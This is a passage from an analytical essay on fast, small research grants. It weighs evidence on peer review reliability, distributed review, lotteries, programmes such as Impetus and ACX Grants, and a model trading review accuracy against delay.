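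AusHSI applicants spent an average of seven days on their 1,200-word applications, about a fifth of the time an NHMRC proposal took but far more than the half-hour Fast Grants advertised. Together, they spent about 78 days for each grant awarded, and the average grant was A$57,000. For NHMRC, the figures were about 173 days and roughly A$627,000. A day of applicants' work therefore brought in about A$740 from AusHSI and A$3,600 from NHMRC. A funder that makes small grants has to keep its application very short, or applicants will spend more time per dollar than they would on a conventional grant.

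AusHSI shows that a funder can run a short process, with interviews and written feedback, without favouring famous applicants. But Barnett and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether a longer process would have picked different projects.

### Short proposals against the full panel

*Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (Herbert, Graves and colleagues, 2015) compared simplified review with the official panels' review of 72 proposals submitted to NHMRC in 2013, half in basic science and half in public health. Two groups of reviewers recruited for the study judged shortened versions of the proposals. One group met in panels of seven. In the other, two reviewers read each proposal separately, as they would for a scientific journal.

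| | Official panel | Panel of seven | Two separate reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | About 100 pages | Nine-page plan, two pages on each investigator | Nine-page plan |
| Meeting | One week | A day and a half | None |
| Cost of review per proposal | A$1,649 | A$1,109 | A$359 |
| Proposals chosen, out of 72 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| Shared with the official panel | | 6 | 1 |
| Overlap expected by chance | | 3.5 | 1.3 |

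The panels of seven matched the official panel's decision on 72 per cent of the proposals, and the pairs of reviewers matched it on 74 per cent. In an earlier survey, Australian researchers typically said they would accept 75 per cent agreement. Herbert and colleagues concluded that the agreement was reasonable and that NHMRC could save A$2.1 million to A$4.9 million a year.

These percentages make the shorter methods look better than they are, because most of the agreement was about which proposals to reject. Someone who rejected all 72 proposals would have agreed with the official panel 79 per cent of the time. The panels of seven picked six of the 15 official winners, somewhat better than chance. The pairs of reviewers picked one, no better than chance, but they chose too few proposals for this result to mean much.

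A second official panel might also have disagreed with the first. Herbert and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which a second NSF panel judged 150 proposals and disagreed with the first on 24 to 30 per cent. When the Academy of Finland had two panels assess the same 65 proposals, they disagreed on 31 to 35 per cent. The panels of seven disagreed with the official one on 28 per cent. Success rates differed between funders, which affects these figures, but cutting the proposal from about 100 pages to a dozen or so does not seem to have changed decisions much more than replacing the reviewers would have.

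The two shorter methods also agreed with each other fairly well. The panels of seven chose four of the six proposals that the pairs had chosen. Chance would have produced an overlap of between one and two, so reviewers evidently got some consistent information from nine pages.

### How often reviewers agree

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 scientists reading each one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. Reliability is 1 if scores depend only on the proposal and 0 if they depend only on the reader and chance.

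Averaging more scores raises reliability because the reviewers' quirks partly cancel out. If a single reviewer has a reliability of *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers, the usual number at NIH, reach only 0.2, and that a funder would need 12 to reach 0.5. The formula gives about 0.08 for one reviewer, so a single reviewer's enthusiasm, which was sometimes enough to win a Fast Grant, is a weak sign of what other reviewers would think.

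The reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because papers and past grants are easy to count. They agreed much less about whether the research mattered. A funder that judges mainly the person will probably make more consistent decisions, but those decisions can still be wrong, and a newcomer has few papers to count.

Discussion can bring reviewers on the same panel closer together without making different panels agree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* and found that an application's outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a talk on the same project, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion.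 After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels reviewing the same applications was −0.05.

Such results are too narrow to show that peer review is arbitrary, as its critics sometimes conclude. Forscher and colleagues used only proposals that NIH eventually funded, though half were early versions that it had first turned down. Reviewers who disagree about how to rank good proposals may still agree that a bad one is bad. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) found reliability above 0.6 across the full range of applications to NIH and another American reviewing body.

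Reading applications more closely does not seem to make reviewers agree much more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed only slightly less than ordinary panel members, and outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more. Adding reviewers has a larger effect. The British government's metascience unit, which studies how to fund research, found that reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, according to Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*.

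A funder with few reviewing hours should therefore probably get several quick opinions on each proposal instead of one careful one. But the evidence does not cover reviews as short as those at Fast Grants, which averaged four to eight minutes. The fastest AusHSI reviewer took 15 minutes, and a reviewer who spends four may miss a fatal flaw in the method that they would notice in half an hour.

### Whether high scores predict good research

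Funders want to know whether a shorter process funds worse science, and agreement with a longer process measures this only indirectly. If the full panel chose badly, a short review that disagreed with it could fund better science.

The available evidence suggests that full panels predict research performance poorly. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* states its main finding in its title, and Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent literature review that called peer review a weak predictor of research performance at best. These studies usually measure papers and citations, which miss much of what makes research valuable, and they cannot follow research that was never funded. A panel might be good at rejecting hopeless projects but bad at ranking the rest, and a study of funded projects would detect only the bad ranking.

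A funder could learn more by randomly assigning applications to a short or long review and following the grants from both groups for several years. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) gathers the published experiments that randomly varied how real journals, conferences and funders judged work, and notes that causal research on peer review is still limited.

Most of the evidence on short review also comes from studies of established academics. The NIH experiments used proposals from scientists who had won NIH grants, and the Australian volunteers in basic science may have been more senior than the typical applicant. With such applicants, even a careless reviewer is choosing among competent people. A funder that attracts many newcomers gets a wider range of quality, so quick reviewers should find it easier to spot the weakest proposals, but their mistakes could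 also be more serious.

### When applicants review one another

In distributed peer review, every applicant must also review other applications in the same round, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Astronomers developed the method to allocate telescope time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the Gemini Observatory's fast programme asked each team to review up to about ten proposals and dropped the proposal of any team that missed the review deadline.

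The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had humanities applicants review each other's proposals and had a conventional panel judge the same ones. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports that the applicants finished in six weeks, while the panel process took 13 or 14. The applicants recommended 10 proposals and the panel recommended 11, but only three proposals were on both lists. Random selection would probably have produced an overlap of one or two.

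The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* calls this a high level of agreement because eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final discussion. That is fair for the early stages, since the applicants and the panel both identified promising proposals, but they mostly chose different ones to fund.

Applicants spent more time reading each proposal than the panel did, a median of about 12 hours in total compared with 45 minutes to four hours. Review was still faster because many people read at the same time and nobody had to wait for a meeting. The applicants were competing for the money, so some might have marked down their rivals. The foundation discarded outlying scores to limit this, and the researchers saw no widespread cheating. Another precaution is to split applicants into two pools and have each pool judge the other's proposals.

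Applicants seemed to tolerate the extra work, as 83 per cent of those who got funded and 60 per cent of those who did not were positive about taking part in such a call again.

Telescopes provide much more data. ALMA, an observatory in Chile, switched from panels to distributed review, and *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) compares the two systems across more than 20,000 proposals. The kinds of proposals that ranked well stayed largely the same, and scientists leading their first proposal still got the worst ranks. The most experienced scientists lost some of their advantage, probably because ALMA also began hiding applicants' names from reviewers.

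At the European Southern Observatory, 172 volunteers graded one another's proposals in a trial that did not affect who got telescope time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports about 40 per cent agreement on which proposals belonged in the top quarter, both for the volunteers and for conventional panels, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

Reviewing in batches may also save time. *Experimenting with Grant Peer Review* (Van den Besselaar and Mom, 2026) compares four fields in which a funder had one team assess several applications at once with four similar fields that used conventional review. The new method was quicker, and most reviewers thought its judgements were at least as good, though reviewers' opinion of their own work is weak evidence of its quality.

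### Drawing lots

If reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, a funder can use a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder draws the winners from those at random. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began doing this for its small research grants in 2022. The academy announced in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) that it would continue the trial until 2028.

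The British Academy reported that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up a growing share of both applicants and winners. Before the trial, they had made 13 per cent of applications and won 11 per cent of awards, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. Since the gap was only two percentage points, removing bias from the final choice could not have changed the list of winners much. The lottery may have had more effect by encouraging applications from people who had thought they stood no chance. The academy had no comparison group under the old rules, so other changes during those years may also have contributed.

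A lottery saves the time a panel would spend ranking proposals of similar quality, but someone still has to read every proposal to decide which ones qualify, so a lottery is not necessarily fast.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out another drawback of drawing lots among all proposals above a threshold. If the threshold is 6 out of 10, a proposal that gets 10 from every reviewer has the same chance as one that gets 6 from every reviewer, and the funder may reject the first and fund the second. A funder could avoid this by funding the clear winners outright and drawing lots only among proposals too close to separate. In *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021) used 134 Swiss fellowship proposals to test a simplified review that reserved the lottery for proposals of similar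 quality.

### Why a shorter form may not save effort

The strongest argument for lotteries concerns applicants' time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) treats a grant round as a contest in which scientists compete by spending time on proposals that they could have spent on research. Each scientist has a project of value *v*. A stronger proposal takes more time to write, but a good idea is easier to write up than a poor one. Writing also sharpens the idea, which in the paper's example makes up for a third of the time spent.

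Suppose project values run from 0.25 to 1, with low values common and high ones rare, and reviewers can tell exactly how strong each proposal is. If the funder supports the top 15 per cent, the worst project it funds has a value of 0.71. Scientists just below that line would work harder on their proposals if they stood to gain by it, so the standard rises until the scientist on the line gains nothing, giving up research worth 0.71 to win a grant worth 0.71. Scientists with better ideas can reach the same standard with less work. Someone with a project of value *v* gives up research worth 0.71² / *v*, which is 0.50 for the best project, with a value of 1.

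Averaging over all the winners gives the first row of the table. The other rows use the same formulas.

| Scheme | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 per cent win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Top 45 per cent qualify, and a third of them win by lot | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Top 15 per cent win, and a grant also brings prestige worth 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.04 |

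In the ordinary contest, proposal writing uses up more than three-quarters of the value of the funded research. The lottery funds weaker projects on average but leaves science better off, because scientists put less work into proposals for a one-in-three chance of a grant than for a certain one. In the third row, scientists also want the grant to advance their careers. They work harder on their proposals, but the same projects win, and science would have been better off without the programme.

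Gross and Bergstrom chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste when few proposals win, because applicants gain less from polishing a proposal if the result is partly luck. The model also leaves out reviewers' time. When they published the model, Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that had measured whether lotteries were more efficient.

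The model could still explain what happened in Australia. If applicants decide how hard to work based on the prize and the competition, they may spend just as long on a shorter form, perfecting fewer pages. Gross and Bergstrom add that NSF tried a two-stage application in two of its biology divisions, partly to reduce the workload, and dropped it after the total workload hardly fell.

Fast Grants may have avoided this because it was new and closed to applicants within a week. The model describes long-running competitions, where scientists have learned how much effort it takes to win. If Fast Grants had become permanent and kept its large grants and low success rate, universities would have had good reason to coach applicants, who could have ended up spending a week on the half-hour form.

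Gross and Bergstrom suggest that funders could also let programme officers look for promising people and projects themselves, so that scientists would not need to write competitive proposals. This would save applicants a lot of time, but it would favour people the officers already know or can easily find.

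## What later fast-funding programmes in other sciences found

By the end of 2021, other funders had copied the short application form and quick decisions of Fast Grants for work unrelated to the pandemic. These programmes were small, and their organisers had no results from a slower funder to compare with their own. But they published more than the founders of Fast Grants did about who applied, how the projects turned out and what concerns they had while running the programmes.

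### Judging ideas without the names

Impetus Grants pays for research on the biology of ageing. Martin Borch Jensen, a biologist who had handed back an NIH award to start a biotechnology company, launched it in autumn 2021. In the Federation of American Scientists' *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*, he says the idea came from hearing Collison describe what Fast Grants had achieved. The results sounded to him much like those of NIH grants that took a year to win, so removing the year's wait seemed an obvious gain.

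The application form was less than a page long, and the team decided on most projects in under three weeks, according to Impetus Grants' *Results of round 1*. Grants went up to $500,000, as in the first Fast Grants call. Unlike Fast Grants, Borch Jensen had reviewers judge how much an idea would matter without knowing whose it was. He also arranged for a leading journal in the field to publish a special issue that would include negative results, so that scientists whose bold ideas failed could still publish a paper.

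In the first round, Impetus funded 98 projects, or 15 per cent of applications. Students and PhDs had a higher success rate, at 26 per cent. Borch Jensen took the number of young winners as a sign that his reviewers chose differently from most funders, though he admitted he had no comparison. That advantage had disappeared by the third round, when Impetus funded only 34 of 1,050 applications. Impetus Grants' *Round 3* (2023) gives success rates of 3.4 per cent for professors and 2.3 per cent for graduate students. With so few grants, a few decisions could explain the difference.

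Laboratories that had never worked on ageing sent in 368 of the 1,050 proposals (35 per cent) and won 12 of the 34 grants (also 35 per cent), so they were as likely to succeed as everyone else. Hiding the names probably helped these newcomers, but only a round with the names left on could confirm it.

Blind review also has a drawback. Impetus asked its reviewers to focus on how much the research mattered, but Forscher and colleagues had found little agreement among reviewers on that question. A funder looking for unusual ideas may accept this disagreement, but luck will play a larger part in its choices.

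Borch Jensen said the hardest part was finding reviewers who knew the field, welcomed new ideas and did not favour their own topics or their friends'. Most of the reviewers are anonymous, but Impetus Grants names Matt Kaeberlein of the University of Washington as a core reviewer and also lists him as a first-round recipient. He may have started reviewing later, and there is no evidence that he judged his own proposal, but outsiders cannot check, as with Hsu's Fast Grant.

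Impetus estimated that traditional funders would not have supported about 27 per cent of its first-round projects, or about 26 of 98. By comparison, 64 per cent of Fast Grants respondents said their work depended on the grant. The two figures come from different people answering different questions, but a funder has an incentive to overestimate this share, which makes Impetus's low estimate easier to believe. If it is right, most of the grants mainly saved time, and saving a year is usually worth less in ageing research than in a pandemic.

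In its account of the first round, the programme also forecast four clinical trials, 11 new research tools and ten candidate treatments. By August 2023, according to *Get Up to $500,000 for Aging Research with Impetus*, several projects had led to papers in journals such as Nature, and Impetus money had gone into three human trials of rapamycin, a drug that extends life in animals. An unrelated website hosts what appears to be a 2026 version of Impetus Grants' homepage, which lists more than 200 papers from 145 projects. That is about 1.4 papers per project, the same ratio as Fast Grants had in June 2021, and it is equally weak evidence of what the money changed.

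Borch Jensen said in an interview that the rapid model "works just fine". At that stage he could only have known that the process ran smoothly. He expected more breakthroughs than a traditional funder would get for the same money, and possibly more failures. He planned to fund ideas only until they had enough early data to persuade NIH to take over, so even successful projects would eventually have to wait for a slow funder.

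### A blogger and his borrowed experts

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started ACX Grants in late 2021. In his call for applications, he said he had copied the idea from Fast Grants and two other programmes. The application form took about 15 minutes, and he planned to announce the winners two to four weeks after the deadline. He accepted proposals on almost anything, including drug development, animal welfare and election campaigns. Alexander put in $250,000 and other donors added $1.3 million. His post *ACX Grants Results* lists 38 awards from 656 applications.

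That breadth made the applications very hard to judge. In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Alexander describes trying to choose between $60,000 for computer simulations of possible antibiotics and $60,000 for a professor's research on gender norms. He could not usefully estimate the value of either. He also knew that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that $1.5 million spent on malaria prevention would save about 300 lives, so his grants had to do more good than that.

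Alexander asked friends and acquaintances for help. His biology committee was a former girlfriend who worked in biotechnology, two of her friends, a regular commenter on the blog and a woman he had met at a party. One turned out to be a semi-professional grantmaker and another a Harvard graduate student in biology. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, while Alexander's guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15.

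If 0.55 is the average correlation between two evaluators, the formula for combining reviewers gives the five of them a reliability of 0.86, compared with 0.2 for three reviewers in the NIH experiment. Alexander's evaluators probably agreed more because his applications varied far more in quality. Some applicants spent nearly all their space explaining why a disease was bad, and one more or less confessed to a serious crime. It is easier to agree on applications like these than on proposals that NIH eventually funded. Agreement also doesn't prove that the evaluators were right, and on three proposals one evaluator gave the highest possible rating while another gave the lowest.

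Some of these disagreements were about danger. One evaluator would favour a project because it let scientists do new things with viruses, and another would object that it could also enable bioterrorism. Alexander turned down some proposals because a reviewer feared that success would help terrorists, dictators or others do harm. More scientific expertise was not enough to settle these cases, because evaluators could agree that a method would work and still disagree about whether anyone should fund it.

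The scientists could also miss non-scientific problems. The biology committee recommended a project that a well-known start-up incubator had once funded. Misha Gurevich, a friend of Alexander's who invested in start-ups, asked why the incubator was not funding it this time, and noticed that the team's recent reports no longer mentioned an impressive executive. Alexander recruited Gurevich as an evaluator.

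Gurevich's question was sensible, but experienced grantmakers took this kind of reasoning much further. They argued that a clever applicant must know about a certain larger foundation, so if that foundation had not funded the project, something was probably wrong with it. Alexander was unsure whether to believe this, but it stopped him from funding some borderline proposals. If every funder reasons this way, a good project can go unfunded because each funder waits for another to go first.

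The opposite mistake is to treat other funders' approval as evidence when they have not looked closely either. Suppose two funders study an applicant and say yes. A third says yes because they did. A fourth now sees three approvals, although only two funders have examined the project. Alexander was tempted to do this himself, and put proposals that Collison had already backed at the top of his pile. He concluded that a small funder adds little by backing only well-credentialled people with prestigious supporters, and has to look for people others have missed, even though most such grants fail.

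By 2025 Alexander had a larger operation. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, a success rate of 6.4 per cent. The 39 grants he could describe publicly total about $1.6 million, an average of $42,000. Expert volunteers in nine subject groups reviewed a shortlist, and about 100 other volunteers were not needed. Alexander still rejected some good ideas because nobody could examine them in enough depth. Two of the winners, including Gurevich, were also evaluators. Alexander disclosed this and brought in an outside funder to help pay for their grants. Fast Grants and Impetus said less about their own conflicts of interest.

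### What became of the ACX projects

Alexander asked the first group of recipients for progress reports after one year and again after about three. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*, the recipients rated their own progress 6.5 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". He pointed out that they might have set their expectations too low or exaggerated to please him.

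Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers the first two rounds, which cost about $3 million. It reports widely varying outcomes but gives no overall success rate. The first round had 40 projects, including two that an anonymous donor paid for. Grantees sent no new report on 13 of the 40, though Scott Alexander could follow some of those through public records.

| First-round project | Grant | Position by mid-2025 |
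|---|---|---|
| Manifold, a site for betting on future events | $20,000 | More than 150,000 user-created markets and several spin-off projects |
| Oxfendazole, a drug for parasitic worms | $150,000 | Collaborating on three mid-stage trials in Peru |
| Growth Teams, advice for poor countries on economic growth | $75,000 | Reported contributing to 2,000 jobs in Rwanda |
| RaDVaC, open-source vaccines | $100,000 | Little public sign of activity since 2022 |
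| Research on how the brain weighs predictions | $40,000 | Researcher found it too hard and returned the money |
| Seeds of Science, an unconventional journal | $6,000 | Published about two dozen articles, then closed |

Any success rate would depend on hard judgements. One grant supported a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The proposal lost, but the city council had put forward another reform to compete with it, and that one passed. Alexander could not decide whether to count this as a success. He was least sure about the science grants, the ones most like Fast Grants, because many had produced papers but he could not tell whether the papers had changed anything. The lobbying groups impressed him most, though he noted that lobbyists are good at making themselves sound successful.

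Alexander tried to estimate the value of the whole programme. Three companies that grew out of the grants were together worth roughly $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5 per cent of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be companies, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. Alexander called this a sanity check, and it can't be much more than that, because it assumes the charitable projects did as well as the companies, which is what he wanted to find out. Much of the companies' value also came from a single success.

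Alexander's lessons about what predicted success were more useful. He disliked finding that well-credentialled people who already looked impressive usually did better than small, improvised teams, though Manifold was the main exception. Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had been to Yale and worked at Google, already had a major foundation's support. It went on to help bring to the United States a technology that lets egg producers avoid killing male chicks. Clear writers and people who worked fast also tended to do well. Manifold's team once built something Alexander needed before some other groups had answered his message. When he had liked an idea but could not see how it would produce results, his doubt nearly always proved correct.

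A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten objected that the finding about credentials could result from how Alexander chose grantees. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants would succeed, both among those with ties to a famous university and among those without. If Alexander can recognise the good applicants in the first group but is nearly guessing in the second, perhaps 60 per cent of the people he funds from the first group would succeed, and only 25 per cent from the second. The difference would then reflect his skill at judging each group. Another reader suggested asking the rejected applicants how their projects had gone, a check that the founders of Fast Grants could also have made.

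Even if credentials predict success, the applicants with the best credentials are also the most likely to find money elsewhere. A funder who chooses by credentials may end up with impressive projects that would mostly have happened anyway. Alexander saw this problem but noted that Innovate Animal Ag did seem to need the money.

### Scientists as small funders

Instead of using a central judge, the Experiment Foundation has individual scientists, called "Science Angels", each run a small grant programme, which is a form of regranting. Its director is David Lang, who also complained that NSF underused its small grants. In *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, Lang (2024) reports that the foundation made 250 grants in three years, mostly under $10,000. A few dozen angels chose them, and Lang, working half-time, was the only employee. If half-time means 1,000 hours a year,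 that comes to about 12 staff hours per grant.

This avoids part of Alexander's difficulty, because each angel can stay within a field they know. But Lang's clearest lesson was that picking early-stage projects is a separate skill from being a good scientist. If he is right, a funder cannot expect good choices just by recruiting eminent researchers, and should try many people in the role and keep the ones who choose well. That requires a way to identify them, and Lang counts the grants in his essay but does not measure what they led to.

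He also argues for small grants, since nobody can predict which projects will work and small grants allow more attempts. He cites an experienced government research funder who found no correlation between a grant's size and the project's success. This is one person's recollection, and it would be a poor reason to shrink every grant. If a funder gives each project what it needs, $10,000 projects and $500,000 projects could succeed equally often, but the expensive ones would still fail on $10,000. A few thousand dollars can test an idea, but could not have paid for a drug trial like TOGETHER.

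### How long the fast programmes lasted

Fast Grants had given away its money by January 2022. Impetus and ACX Grants have each completed three rounds, but over very different lengths of time.

| Programme | Awards | Share of applications funded | Time to a decision at first | Time to a decision later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 2020 to 2022 | About 4 per cent | 2 days promised | 14 days promised |
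| Impetus Grants | Three rounds, 2021 to 2023 | 15 per cent, later 3 per cent | Mostly under 3 weeks | About 2 weeks at most |
| ACX Grants | Three rounds, 2021 to 2025 | 6, 10 and 6 per cent | 2 to 4 weeks promised | About 6 weeks, then 8 |

Impetus stayed fast in its third round, which closed to applications on 15 September 2023, and the team finished before the end of the month. ACX Grants slowed down between its second and third rounds. Scene Wiki's *ACX Grants*, an index of Alexander's posts, shows that he expected to announce the second round's results on 9 February 2024, six weeks after the deadline, and published the third round's on 13 October 2025, just over eight weeks after the deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) had set that deadline, 15 August, and a goal of paying winners by 1 November.

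For someone with a new idea, the gaps between rounds matter much more than a few extra weeks of review. The last two ACX deadlines were more than 19 months apart, so a person whose idea came at a random time between them would have waited almost ten months on average to apply, then another two for an answer. That is about a year, roughly what a successful NIH applicant can expect. NIH decides slowly but takes new applications three times a year. Impetus decided faster than ACX Grants but then left a longer gap. According to what appears to be the 2026 version of its homepage, it was still seeking at least $5 million for a fourth round.

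Both programmes ran when somebody had the money and energy to run them, and neither gap seems to have followed from poor results. Impetus spent only about 1 per cent of donations on overhead, partly because trainees from Borch Jensen's mentoring scheme built the website and did much of the administration, but it had to persuade donors again before each round. ACX Grants depended on one man's willingness to do the work and on his savings, which came from cryptocurrency and later from shares in AI companies. After the first round he wrote that he hoped to invent a new kind of charitable institution so that he would not have to run another, but he went on to run two more. In 2025 he thought he could afford about five further rounds, with the next likely to begin in late 2026 or early 2027.

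Alexander also had trouble paying people. His bank capped transfers, PayPal took 2 to 3 per cent, and some transfers failed. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, handled most of the first payments, and Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold, took over in the second round, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*.

Projects also need lasting funding. The oxfendazole group used donations for laboratory and animal studies, but NIH is paying for all three trials in Peru.

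### The Arc Institute

Collison and Hsu, two of the three Fast Grants founders, went on to start the Arc Institute in 2021 with Silvana Konermann, who had led the Fast Grants reviewers. Arc supports scientists for eight years without tying the money to a project, so it has little reason to choose them in 48 hours. A bad appointment could occupy a laboratory for most of a decade, whereas a weak Fast Grant cost about $192,000 and was over within months.

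This suggests that Collison and Hsu valued freedom more than quick decisions, at least for ordinary science, which fits Collison's reaction to the survey of recipients. Whether they were right will have to be judged from Arc's results.

Arc's scientists can also start on a new idea at once, as the Glasgow virus centre did in 2020. But Arc selects only a few people, and this does not help researchers elsewhere who have good ideas but no money. Cowen, the third founder, kept making small grants to such people through Emergent Ventures. Both Emergent Ventures and ACX Grants backed a Nigerian scientist developing treatments from viruses that kill bacteria. Emergent Ventures did so first, and Alexander gave it much of the credit.

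## When a fast decision is worth more than a careful one

Careful review helps a funder avoid bad projects, but it also delays good ones. A simple model can show when the extra accuracy is worth the delay. Its numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real programme.

### A model of delay and error

Suppose each project a funder supports is good with probability *p*. A good project is worth *B* if it starts at once and loses value at a rate of λ for each month of waiting, *t*. A bad project produces nothing useful and does harm *H*, on top of the money it wastes. The expected value of a grant is then:

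*p* · *B* · e^(−λ*t*) − (1 − *p*) · *H*

The formula leaves out the cost of the grant, which is the same however long the funder takes to decide.

Suppose a fast review takes half a month, and half of the projects it picks are good (*p* = 0.5). A slow review takes eight months, about as long as an NIH applicant waits for a decision, and 60 per cent of its picks are good (*p* = 0.6). The table assumes that bad projects do no harm (*H* = 0).

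| Rate of loss per month, λ | Time for a project to lose half its value | Fast review | Slow review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 years | 0.50*B* | 0.55*B* |
| 0.0243 | 2.4 years | 0.49*B* | 0.49*B* |
| 0.05 | 14 months | 0.49*B* | 0.40*B* |
| 0.10 | 7 months | 0.48*B* | 0.27*B* |

The slow review is better when research keeps its value for years, and the two break even when λ is about 0.024. A rate of 0.10 is plausible for April 2020, when Fast Grants wanted projects that could help within six months. At that rate, even a slow review that made no mistakes would do worse than the fast one, because its good projects would be worth only 0.45*B* by the time they started.

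The longest extra wait worth accepting for a more accurate review is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two accuracies, divided by λ. For accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5, that is about 18 months when λ is 0.01 and 1.8 months when λ is 0.10. Funders can also choose a review of intermediate length. If a funder took 35 days to decide, the average at RADx Tech, and 60 per cent of its picks were good, its grants would be worth 0.53*B* when λ is 0.10, more than under either review in the table.

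The same calculation supports the founders' decision to replace their 48-hour promise with a 14-day one. At a λ of 0.10, a project loses about 4 per cent of its value over the extra 12 days, so the longer review is worthwhile if it raises the share of good projects from 50 to just over 52 per cent.

Some projects lose most of their value at a deadline rather than steadily. A poll meant to inform an election campaign is about as useful in the first week of the campaign as in the second, but almost useless after the vote. A funder can take its time on such a project as long as the work will still finish before the deadline.

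### When a bad grant does harm

Accuracy matters more if bad projects do harm. At a λ of 0.10, fast review is better than slow review until *H* is about twice *B*. But by then neither is worth running, because the expected harm outweighs the benefit once *H* passes 0.95*B* for fast grants and 0.67*B* for slow ones. When harms are that large, a funder should reject the projects rather than review them slowly.

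When research loses value more slowly, smaller harms can make the slow review better than the fast one. At a λ of 0.03, this happens once *H* exceeds about a fifth of *B*, and grants are still well worth making at that point.

During the pandemic, a weak drug trial could do harm by taking patients from a better one or by making a useless drug look effective. The ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman warned about both in April 2020, as reported in *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020). They argued that urgency and scarcity made rigorous standards more important, and that researchers should join large studies testing several treatments side by side.

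Many COVID-19 trials were already duplicating one another. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials planned, under way or finished by 9 April 2020, with a median target of only 120 participants. Researchers were also testing the treatments from the 11 largest trials in 169 smaller ones.

*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. Of the 194 that could be judged on whether they avoided repeating earlier work, had a sound design and could recruit enough people, only 30 per cent passed all three tests. The standard was strict. More than half of the later-stage trials fell short on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug, but an unblinded trial can still give a useful answer. Trials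 with a site in the United States had more trouble recruiting than the others, perhaps because they competed with one another for patients.

Neither study compared trials by how quickly they received funding, so these findings do not show that quick funding produced the weak trials. A funder can also decide quickly to pay for a careful study. Fast Grants did this with TOGETHER, the kind of shared trial that London and Kimmelman recommended.

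*Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks* (Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar trade-off in approving drugs. In the model, a late approval leads to more deaths, but approving a useless drug also does harm because people who think they are protected stop taking precautions. If each infected person infects two others, the best trial has 242 patients in each group and allows a 7.1 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work, compared with the customary limit of 5 per cent. If each infects four others, the best trial shrinks to 158 patients per group and the acceptable chance of error rises to 17.3 per cent.

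This gives up a lot of accuracy for speed. Chaudhuri and colleagues assumed that 23 per cent of candidate drugs work. If a trial detects 90 per cent of those, about 79 per cent of the drugs approved in the slower epidemic would work, compared with 61 per cent in the faster one. Even in the faster epidemic, the trial would need more than 300 people under their model. The acceptable error also depends on the treatment. They point out that a vaccine that could provoke a dangerous immune reaction needs a stricter test than an air filter.

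### Scarce reviewers and impatient applicants

The formula values one grant at a time, so it doesn't account for a funder that has more money than its reviewers have time to award. Suppose a funder can afford 100 grants this year, and its reviewers have 400 hours. A fast review takes four hours for each grant made, including the time spent on rejected applications, and a slow review takes 20. With fast reviews, the funder can award all 100 grants, worth about 50*B* when λ is 0.01. Slow reviews would produce better grants on average, but only 20 of them, worth about 11*B* in total.

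This assumes there are 100 projects of similar quality to fund. The unspent money also remains available the following year, so the loss is temporary if the funder can find more reviewers. If it can't, the unspent balance keeps growing.

Applicants may also take another job while they wait. A writer from Manifund, the charity that handled later ACX Grants payments, calls an early "yes" crucial in the post *find funding fast*. The writer has been both an applicant and a grantmaker, but Manifund prides itself on speed.

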